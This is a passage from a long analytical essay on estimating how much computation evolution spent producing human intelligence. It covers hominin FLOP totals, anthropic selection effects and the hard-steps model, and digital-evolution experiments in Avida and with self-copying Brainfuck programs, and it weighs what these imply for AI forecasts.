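Cotra and Shulman and Bostrom all start counting at the first nervous systems, but other starting points are possible. Someone could start with the first cells, because nothing later would have happened without them. Someone else could start with the first hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, because apes already had large brains and only the hominins went on to do mathematics. Whatever the starting point, the formula is the same:

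total FLOP = duration in seconds × average population × FLOP/s per brain.

The hominin branch is about six million years old, or 1.9 × 10^14 seconds. If 10^5 hominins were alive at any time and each brain performed 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, nearly seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor. The hominin total equals the computation of 20 billion human brains running for thirty years each.

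The population is the least certain input. Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit of 10^7 people before farming would raise the total to 2 × 10^36 FLOP. According to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), brains grew about fourfold over the period, so the figure for each brain is too high for the early hominins, but a factor of four makes little difference here.

The table applies the formula to other starting points. Most rows use Cotra's figures for worms but don't round the duration as she does, so the total since the first neurons comes to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. The number of microbes and the date for elephants are from Shulman and Bostrom, the date for *Homo erectus* is from Yudkowsky, and the other dates are round numbers.

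| Start of the search | Years ago | Animals counted | FLOP/s per brain | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 4 billion | About 5 × 10^30 microbes, later joined by 10^21 worms | 0 for microbes, 10^4 for worms | 2 × 10^41 |
| First neurons | 600 million | 10^21 worms | 10^4 | 2 × 10^41 |
| First vertebrates | 500 million | 10^21 worms | 10^4 | 2 × 10^41 |
| Early mammals (last ancestor shared with elephants) | 100 million | 10^21 worms | 10^4 | 3 × 10^40 |
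| First primates | 70 million | 10^21 worms | 10^4 | 2 × 10^40 |
| First hominins | 6 million | 10^21 worms | 10^4 | 2 × 10^39 |
| First hominins | 6 million | 10^5 hominins | 10^15 | 2 × 10^34 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million | Under 10^7 humans | 10^15 | Under 6 × 10^35 |

The two hominin rows show that the starting date matters less than which animals we count. Six million years is 1% of the time since the first neurons, so starting later would by itself reduce the total only a hundredfold. Counting 10^5 hominins instead of the world's worms reduces it by another factor of 100,000.

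The table has no row that counts only our own ancestors among the early mammals or primates, because that would require estimating the sizes of breeding populations that left few fossils. Their total computation was almost certainly far below the anchor as well. If an early mammal had 10^8 neurons, and each neuron took 10^4 FLOP/s, the rate implied by Tegmark's figures for the human brain, the ancestral population would have needed about 30 trillion animals at all times to perform 10^41 FLOP in 100 million years.

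### What an engineer gets for free

The argument for starting the count late is that engineers can skip some of evolution's work, such as evolving a cell's energy supply. Shulman and Bostrom report that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a similar argument in 2008. The key insights for AI might lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Legg therefore expected that people could repeat evolution's progress in much less time and with much less computation, though he acknowledged that evolution's full resources were far out of reach.

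Skipping the first three billion years does not lower the totals in the table, because microbes have no neurons. It does greatly reduce the number of organisms to test, which matters if each test requires other computation, such as simulating a cell's chemistry.

The same reasoning could justify a much later start. An engineer who already had software with the abilities of an ape would need to repeat only the last six million years of the search. A billion of Carlsmith's V100 chips could perform the 2 × 10^34 FLOP for that period in about 6,000 years, compared with 32 billion years for Cotra's anchor. That is still impractical, but reducing the computation by a few orders of magnitude would make it feasible.

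The argument against starting the count late is that later evolution depended on what earlier evolution had produced. Shulman and Bostrom cite Baum's view that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, including a way of organising the genome that is a valuable representation for evolutionary search. Early evolution may have improved how genomes encode organisms, as well as the organisms themselves, so that later mutations were more likely to be useful.

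Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that all three use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, such as *PAX6*. Those genes were already present in the animals' common ancestor. A count that began when the separate kinds of eye appeared would leave out the computation that produced the parts they share. Brains may have a similar history. In a set of slides, Shulman lists the possibility that the flatworm-like ancestor of octopuses, crows and elephants had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

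The hominins inherited even more. Yudkowsky says that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains and share most of their neural architecture. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence. On this comparison, 2 × 10^34 FLOP covers only what evolution added to chimpanzee intelligence.

Yudkowsky also explains why a search that started with tiny brains might never have reached human intelligence. A better way of processing information helps an animal less if it has few neurons to run it on. Halving a mutation's benefit doubles the time it takes to spread and halves its chance of spreading at all. If every step toward an ability brought a thousandth of the benefit, he argues, the ability would not evolve at all, rather than just evolving more slowly.

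Baum's point therefore seems to be a serious problem for a late start, and it makes Lin's objection more specific. Lin argued that an engineer has to supply a space of designs that a blind search can explore. If Baum is right, evolution improved its own design space during the period that a late start leaves out. The hominin total applies only to an engineer who has both a system with an ape's abilities and an encoding in which small random changes sometimes improve that system. Current methods might produce the system without the encoding.

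### Do worms count?

A critic of Scott Alexander's February 2026 post about Cotra's forecast objected that nematodes account for more than 90% of the anchor. The critic argued that the computation of individual worms obviously had no bearing on how humans evolved, so the figure must be meaningless. Alexander had defended the forecast by saying that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that removing them would barely change her result. The critic replied that if a forecaster includes absurd extremes, we have reason to distrust the other estimates too, even if the extremes cancel.

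The size of the anchor does not depend on nematodes. Counting insects instead would give a similar total, and Ahuja and Schmidt's estimates from sunlight do not count animals. But insects were not our ancestors either, and most sunlight fell on organisms that were not our ancestors. The objection therefore applies to any estimate that includes all life. The question is whether evolution outside our ancestry was part of the search that produced us.

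In the most direct sense, selection among nematodes was not part of the search that produced human intelligence, because natural selection acts among animals that can breed with one another. A helpful mutation in a nematode could not enter a hominin's genome, and hominins did not have to leave more offspring than nematodes.

Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas for how a helpful mutation spreads. If its carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average in a population of N individuals, a single new copy has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. When it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the probability is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. Yudkowsky offers this time as a reason not to be too intimidated by evolution's long head start.

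We can use the same formulas to see which individuals contribute to the search. If a particular helpful mutation arises in a fraction u of births, a population of constant size N gets Nu new copies in each generation, and about 2sNu of them eventually spread. Doubling the population doubles the number that spread, but N includes only animals that can pass genes to one another's descendants, so nematodes add nothing to N for hominins.

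Even within one species, the headcount N overstates the effective size of the search. Biologists use the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance changes gene frequencies as fast as it does in the real one. It is usually smaller than the headcount because some individuals leave many more offspring than others and populations occasionally crash. If a beneficial mutation with advantage s arises at rate u per individual, Nu copies appear each generation, and each has about a 2sN_e/N chance of spreading. This gives about 2sN_eu successes per generation, so the headcount cancels out. Geneticists often put the long-term effective size for human ancestors at around 10^4, a tenth of the population assumed above. An engineer who could avoid simulating the excess individuals might need only 2 × 10^33 FLOP to match the hominin search.

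Counting only ancestors could reduce the total for the whole period just as sharply. Some worms would still count, because the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature. Suppose its species had 10^15 individuals, a millionth of the number of nematodes alive today, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the rate for 10^5 hominins. Even over 600 million years, a population of that size would have performed only 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

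One reason to include animals outside our ancestry is that they may have been part of the environment that made intelligence useful, as food, predators, parasites or competitors. An engineer might then have to simulate them in some form, though a simulated worm would not need a working nervous system if it mattered only because it loosens the soil.

The other reason is that many lineages were evolving at once, and nobody could have known in advance which one would lead to human intelligence. If many animal lineages had some chance of producing human-level intelligence, an engineer repeating the search might have to simulate the ones that failed as well as the one that succeeded. Counting only our ancestors would give the computation needed by an engineer who already knew which branch to follow.

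This is a good reason to count other lineages of large-brained animals, but a poor reason to count all the computation for 10^21 nematodes. An engineer who saw that a kind of worm still had only a few hundred neurons after millions of years could stop simulating it and use the computation elsewhere. That would give the search a small amount of guidance without requiring a theory of intelligence.

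The critic is therefore right that the anchor is a poor estimate of how much neural computation went into the search that produced humans. But the anchor still works as an upper limit, which is how Karnofsky uses it, because including irrelevant animals such as worms only makes the limit looser. Including them is a much bigger problem for a sceptic who cites 10^41 FLOP as evidence that blind search is wasteful, because much of the apparent waste may have had nothing to do with the search.

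### Whether the last steps were harder

A single total for all of evolution doesn't show how fast the difficulty rises as minds improve, which is the question raised by Naam's example of diminishing returns. Looking at the hominin period can help, because it separates the step from ape to human from everything before it. If we count all animals throughout, that step took about 1% of the computation since the first neurons.

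Yudkowsky's 2013 argument builds on the same comparison. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people have gone to the Moon. He concludes that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware, because otherwise hominins would have needed something like a hundredfold increase in brain size.

Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of hominin brains that more thinking continued to bring substantial benefits. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy, but if extra thinking was still valuable, selection could favour a larger brain that used more energy than before. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting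 becomes more efficient, people may spend more on it in total.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He accepts that these named fossils are arbitrary markers, but he thinks that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech show steady or somewhat accelerating progress.

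Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably became stronger, since competition between hominins would have depended more and more on brains. Much stronger selection could hide a rise in difficulty, but he argues that there is a limit to how much it can explain. A mutation that brought only a tiny advantage would spread very slowly and would probably be lost. And when mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, A has to become common before selection can favour B, so only a limited number of such steps fit into a few hundred thousand generations.

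He allows one exception, if hominins preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer. Small gains in intelligence would then have brought large gains in fitness, and selection could have continued.

The argument seems reasonable as evidence that blind search did not become drastically harder just below the human level. Its weakest part is that there is no scale for comparing the gain up to *Homo erectus* with the gain after it. Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished, other species should have nearly caught up with us, just as many species are poisonous and none dominates. But Neanderthals came close, with brains that may have been larger than ours. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions, in which they include the loss of all other hominids, so the absence of rivals today is weak evidence of how hard they were to evolve.

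The trend toward larger brains may also have ended. Yudkowsky takes the Neanderthals as evidence that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. Difficult births could explain why heads did not become enormous, but he doubts that they are the whole explanation, since many people with larger-than-average heads are born safely. He concludes that the benefit of extra thinking, or of extra brain tissue, may have levelled off.

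He nevertheless expects the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans to be fairly easy for engineers too. Natural selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans, so if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach ours. But he admits that the relative difficulty could differ for engineers. If they did need the ninety years, he would suspect that they had matched what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like its brain, much as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. This exception seems large, since engineers have no particular reason to follow evolution's route.

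The hominin record makes it less likely that intelligence itself becomes abruptly harder to improve near the human level. But this doesn't directly answer Allen and Greaves, because scientists could still find intelligence harder to understand, as the complexity brake implies.

Culture may also explain much of the apparent gain. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in other species death wipes out most of what each generation has learned, whereas humans pass much of it on. Yudkowsky himself discusses a similar objection, that the Moon landing exaggerates how much better one human brain is than one chimpanzee brain because it depended on large populations and on knowledge built up through speech and writing. The ability to accumulate knowledge might also be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case further improvements to the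 brain would not bring comparable gains. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important thresholds. But if culture produced most of the difference, the brain improved less over the 2 × 10^34 FLOP of hominin brain activity than human achievements suggest, and his evidence against diminishing returns is weaker.

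## Whether Earth's success hides the true cost

All the totals so far come from Earth, where evolution produced intelligence. If evolution fails to do so on most planets with life, Earth's total leaves out the computation used on those planets. Only planets where evolution succeeded have inhabitants who can estimate how much computation their evolution used.

This bias is an observation selection effect, which arises when we can only make an observation in places that meet some condition. Shulman explains it in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it here suggests that it isn't that hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because intelligent creatures always find that intelligence evolved on their planet.

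### The planets that failed

Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on one in a million planets with life, and that brains on each of the million perform as much computation as they did on Earth, which Cotra estimates at 10^41 FLOP. The expected total per success is then 10^47 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom describe a far more extreme possibility, which they call Hard Intelligence, in which human-level intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. The expected total would then be 10^1041 FLOP.

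This multiplication assumes that the failed planets had animals with brains. If they never got beyond bacteria, they add nothing to a total that counts only neural computation. So if the luck was in the origin of life or of complex cells, the total of 10^41 FLOP doesn't change. That luck also matters little to an engineer, who doesn't have to repeat either step.

Allowing for luck late in evolution might not add too much computation either. If nearly every planet that got as far as apes then failed to produce anything like humans, a programmer could save a copy of the simulated population at the ape stage and rerun only what follows. At the previous section's estimate of 2 × 10^34 FLOP for the hominins, a million reruns would take 2 × 10^40 FLOP, less than Cotra's anchor for a single planet. The programmer would have to recognise that the apes were worth saving, which adds some guidance to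 the search.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know all this and discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

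The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning those you count as relevantly like yourself. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

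Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Before you see the room number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two become equally likely.

The table shows both assumptions applied to the coin and to evolution. For evolution, the alternative to Hard Intelligence is Non-hard Intelligence, the hypothesis that evolution produces intelligence on most planets with life.

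| Question | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, before you see the room number | Heads and tails equally likely | Tails favoured 100 to 1 |
| Coin, after you find you are in the first ten rooms | Heads favoured 100 to 1 | Heads and tails equally likely |
| Hard or Non-hard Intelligence, given that we evolved | No change | Non-hard favoured by about 10^1000 to 1 |

With SSA and a reference class such as humans or evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not help us choose between the two hypotheses, because every evolved civilisation comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. With SIA, our existence is almost conclusive evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to 1, the overall odds would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10^976 to 1.

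SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilisations would find, as we do, that intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on their planet, and aliens might have reached Earth before humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

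SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives any credence to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, object that SIA would make it hard to reject a bizarre theory that gave every planet an enormous number of copies on "other planes". This seems a good reason not to base the upper limit on SIA alone. The evidence from biology matters much more under SSA.

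### Animals that became intelligent separately

Under SSA, we can learn most from traits that our own existence did not require. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligence that evolved separately in animals outside our ancestry, an example of convergent evolution.

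The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our lineage about 100 million years ago, also use tools, and some pass mirror tests of self-recognition.

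These cases are evidence against the idea that complex learning and tool use required extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems existed. If they had, we would expect to find them only among our ancestors and close relatives.

Cases of convergent evolution do not rule out luck before the lineages separated. The shared ancestor already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Computer models of individual neurons predict their behaviour well but could still miss something important. Earth may also have been unusually favourable to all these lineages.

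Similar behaviour can also come from different brains. A mammal's cortex is arranged in layers, while much of a bird's forebrain consists of clusters of cells. Evolution found a solution at least twice if birds and mammals evolved their circuits for complex learning separately, but perhaps only once if they inherited the essential circuits from their common ancestor. Separate origins would be better evidence that complex learning is easy to evolve, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal's way of thinking may not extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods do not.

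Octopuses, crows and elephants are clever, but none has reached human-level intelligence, so getting from such animals to humans may have required a hard step. Shulman lists this as one of the main remaining possibilities.

### Hard steps and the time left on Earth

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about half the Sun's lifetime to evolve. The biology of evolution and the physics of stars seemed unrelated, so he saw no reason for the two times to be so close. He considered three explanations:

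- If intelligence usually evolves in much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet.
- If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is a coincidence, which Carter thought implausible.
- If it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time. The few that succeed must do so before their star becomes too hot, and will usually do so late.

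Carter accepted the third explanation, which implies that intelligent life is rare. He proposed that evolution had to complete one or more hard steps, each with an average waiting time much longer than the time available. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the chance of completing n such steps in order within a time T is proportional to T^n. With five steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times as likely, as long as the chance remains small.

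The last of n hard steps on a successful planet therefore tends to come late, with an average of 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period left over. Earth has used about 4.5 billion years and may have about 1.1 billion left, or about a fifth of the total, which suggests four hard steps. With seven, only 21% of successful planets would complete them as early as Earth did, according to a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With a hundred, the same formula gives about three in ten billion.

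The estimated number of steps has changed with climate models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that Carter originally suggested one or two, when scientists thought life had another four billion years left. He later suggested five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), and other researchers have found that as many as 12 could fit the data.

We can learn much less from the model about how hard each step was. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful run, the times are 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks take clearly less time than the others, but the three hardest take similar times, because any attempt that spent much longer on them would have failed. Even if one lock took a million years on average, it would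 take less than an hour in every successful run.

Shulman and Bostrom use the model to argue that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all and the last produced humans, the chance that another fell within the last six million years is about 0.5%. A long series of lucky accidents near the end of human evolution is therefore unlikely.

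A contributor to the forum thread *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* goes further and argues that the step from apes to humans was probably not hard at all, because hard steps should be separated by hundreds of millions of years and this one took only a few million. But that reasoning works only if the wait began with the split from chimpanzees. The wait for the same breakthrough may have begun much earlier, among monkeys or even earlier mammals, so one very hard step just before humans is still compatible with the model.

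Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of luck that wouldn't show up in the timing of evolution. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet, but only a few kinds can develop into human-level brains. Whichever kind appears first may take over the available niches and prevent better ones from evolving. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, and those that did would show no unusual delay. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* uses the term "try-once" step for an event that succeeds or fails immediately, with no second chance.

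### What the fossil dates can and cannot show

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate how long each would usually take. They gave an equal chance to every order of magnitude for each average waiting time, from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10^19 years.

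They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that observers only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved. In a version where the three transitions were life, complex cells and intelligence, they found only a 0.2% probability that the waiting times were short enough to give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. The probability that this chance was above one in 10^12 was about 6%, and the probability that it was above one in 10^24 was 30%.

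These results depend heavily on the longest average waiting time the calculation allowed. The dates can rule out very fast transitions, but they cannot distinguish an average wait of 10^12 years from one of 10^19. With a limit of about 40 billion years, the calculation would give a 10% probability that the chance of success is above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unrealistic, but no fossil evidence establishes the much higher one they used. Their calculation is therefore better evidence that intelligent life could be extremely rare than it is for any particular correction to evolution's computation. Much of the rarity may also come from the origins of life and complex cells, which came before neurons.

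A second, independent origin would be much stronger evidence that a step is not extremely unlikely than an earlier date would be. Multicellular life has arisen more than 40 times, so it cannot be astronomically unlikely. For most of the other proposed hard steps, biologists know of only one surviving example.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. A transition can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have made it and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria over a billion years ago, and many biologists treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 100 million years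 ago. Mills and colleagues note that biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably have no evidence of them.

The first lineage to make a transition may also prevent others from repeating it, by taking the available niches or changing the environment. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally, before our species drove its rivals to extinction.

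They argue that humans arrived late because Earth could not have supported them earlier. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. If photosynthesis made the rise in oxygen more or less inevitable, our late arrival does not require extraordinary luck.

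This weakens Carter's argument considerably, because he had seen no particular reason for a long delay. But a delay explains only why a transition didn't happen sooner, and the transition could still have been unlikely once conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version in which land vertebrates and then intelligence had to wait for oxygen. That version gave faster transitions more weight, but still put over 60% of the probability on chances below one in 10^12.

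Andrew Watson takes a position between the two. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), he treats each hard step as the start of a planet-wide change that takes hundreds of millions of years to complete. With those delays, his model suggests only two or three hard steps on the way to humans.

### How far the correction could go

Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which they credit to Erdil. It would raise Cotra's anchor from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP. The correction, as described in the forum thread, divides evolution's computation by the probability that this amount of search is enough to produce intelligence. Six orders of magnitude corresponds to a probability of one in a million. There is no biological evidence for that particular figure, and the thread's opening post warns that the probability is so hard to bound that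 the estimate could become worthless. Another participant guessed that the correction should add only about one order of magnitude of uncertainty in each direction.

The division may also exaggerate what an engineer would need. One commenter points out that searching on N separate planets is much less useful than running one search N times as long. A planet that has completed two of three hard steps loses that progress when its star becomes too hot, but a search on a computer can continue.

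The T^n rule gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a planet has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a series of equally hard steps in the time available. If there is only one step, a computer would need a million times as long on average. It would need about 1,400 times as long for two steps, 160 times for three and 30 times for five. Three such steps after the first neurons would raise 10^41 FLOP to around 10^43 or 10^44, well short of 10^47. Steps of unequal difficulty would take longer. Extra time would not help after a failed try-once step, and the engineer would have to go back and start again.

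The correction makes the upper limit less secure for optimists. Under SIA the limit needs at most a modest increase, but under SSA it could be far too low if the first nervous systems were unusually easy to extend or the step from apes to humans was extremely hard. Raising the limit by six orders of magnitude, whether for this correction or for simulating the environment, would delay the date when evolution's computation becomes affordable by about forty years.

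The estimate of 10^41 FLOP may leave out an enormous number of failures, which strengthens sceptics' argument that blind search is impractical. But this possibility does little to show that AI systems will improve slowly after they reach human level, because any luck needed to reach that level will already have occurred.

If evolution was lucky, that would most strengthen the view that we can learn little about AI from the 10^41 FLOP figure, although Yudkowsky's version of that view never depended on luck. Lin says engineers would have to supply a searchable space of designs. If our worm-like ancestor had a rare kind of nervous system that was easy to extend, evolution found such a space by luck, and engineers who start from a different space cannot rely on 10^41 FLOP being enough.

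## What complex functions cost in digital evolution and in theory

Researchers can't rerun Earth's history, but they can run a much smaller evolutionary search on a computer many times, count the failures and change which abilities earn a reward. This lets them see how much harder a complex ability is to evolve when its parts are useless on their own.

### Evolving a logic function in Avida

In digital evolution, self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. The most widely used system is Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. An Avida program's genome is a sequence of simple instructions. To reproduce, the program copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain computations get extra processor time, so they reproduce faster.

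Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study a function called EQU ("equals"). A program that performs EQU takes two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions, NAND, performs logic. It outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1, and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

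The researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. A function that needed n NAND operations multiplied a program's share of processor time by 2^n, so the simplest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program could earn each reward only once in its life, and an output with even one wrong digit earned nothing.

Each run started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. The program used 15 of these to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each copied program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Every new program replaced a neighbour or its parent, which kept the population constant. A run lasted about 15,900 generations, based on the speed at which the original program copied itself.

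EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 runs. In another 360 populations, the researchers left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and 124 (34%) evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. Those populations tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million per run compared with 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, after a mixture of helpful, neutral and harmful changes. The program that first performed it had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program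 to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Deleting every candidate worse than its parent to save computation would have blocked those routes.

### The price of one success

With all nine functions rewarded, the 50 runs tested about 610 million genomes and produced 23 successes, or one for every 27 million genomes. This somewhat overstates the number of genomes needed, since the runs continued after EQU had evolved. In the lineage described above, EQU appeared just over a quarter of the way through the run.

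The runs used little computation. Each executed about 10^10 Avida instructions, which works out to about 2 × 10^10 per success. That is close to the 10^10 FLOP that the image network ResNet-152 uses to classify a single picture, although an Avida instruction is not a FLOP and a real computer needs several operations to simulate one.

Drawing programs at random could take far longer. There are 26^19, or about 8 × 10^26, possible programs of 19 instructions. If only one of them performed EQU, finding it would take that many draws on average, 3 × 10^19 times as many as the evolving populations needed. The true ratio is probably smaller, because other programs of that length may also work. The evolved solutions varied widely, with a median of 28 essential instructions. The experiment did not measure what fraction of all programs perform EQU.

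The runs that rewarded only EQU provide a measured comparison, but a much weaker one. None of the 50 runs succeeded, so we can be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 6% per run, which means at least 370 million genomes per success. Rewarding simpler functions therefore reduced the number of genomes needed by a factor of at least 14. The real factor may be enormous, but establishing that would take more than 50 runs.

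Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer to doubts that complex features can evolve, but an engineer still has to find suitable intermediate rewards. For EQU this was easy, because the researchers knew that all nine functions could be built from NAND. They didn't need to know the route, since no single simpler function was essential.

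Some of the intermediate steps might come from competition instead of a programmer's list. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, another Avida study, attributes such steps to coevolution, in which populations evolve in response to one another.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Avida programs can copy themselves from the start, so selection acts on them immediately. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code and no hand-written self-copying program.

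The experiment started with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a modified version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. Each round paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for at most 8,192 steps, then cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup. A running program could overwrite parts of itself and its partner. The experiment had no fitness function.

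In 40% of 1,000 runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. If every program took part in one interaction per round, a full run had about 10^9 interactions, and there was one takeover for every 2.6 × 10^9 interactions. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation. Only three of 1,000 shorter runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so a successful copier was rarely present at the start. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

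Their method could detect copiers only after they had spread, and many probably died out first. When the researchers put a hand-written copier into the soup, it took over in only 22% of runs. In a follow-up paper, *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two of the original authors, developed a test for individual programs. The test runs a program through five rounds of copying with random partners and checks whether most of the program's bytes keep reappearing in the same places. With this test, and a somewhat different version of the language, they could count how many programs it took to find the first copier.

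| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 × 10^6 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 × 10^6 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 4.5 × 10^5 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 9.4 × 10^4 |

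The soup needed about a sixth as many programs as drawing bytes with equal probability. But random drawing did better than the soup once the draws included more instructions. The value 64 also helps, because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. The best mixture of bytes needed about 1/53 as many programs as the soup. Knierim and colleagues give this advantage as 25 times, which is roughly right if you count interactions, but each interaction produces two programs to test.

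Knierim and colleagues also tried changing a few bytes at a time, since each interaction in the soup changes only about 1–2% of them. When each byte had a 1% chance of changing and all new values were equally likely, the random process tested about 90 times as many programs as the soup. With new values drawn from the soup's own mixture of bytes, it tested about four times as many, and with the best mixture, only a fifth as many. They conclude that interaction between these programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction does help programs that copy themselves to spread, which independent random changes cannot do.

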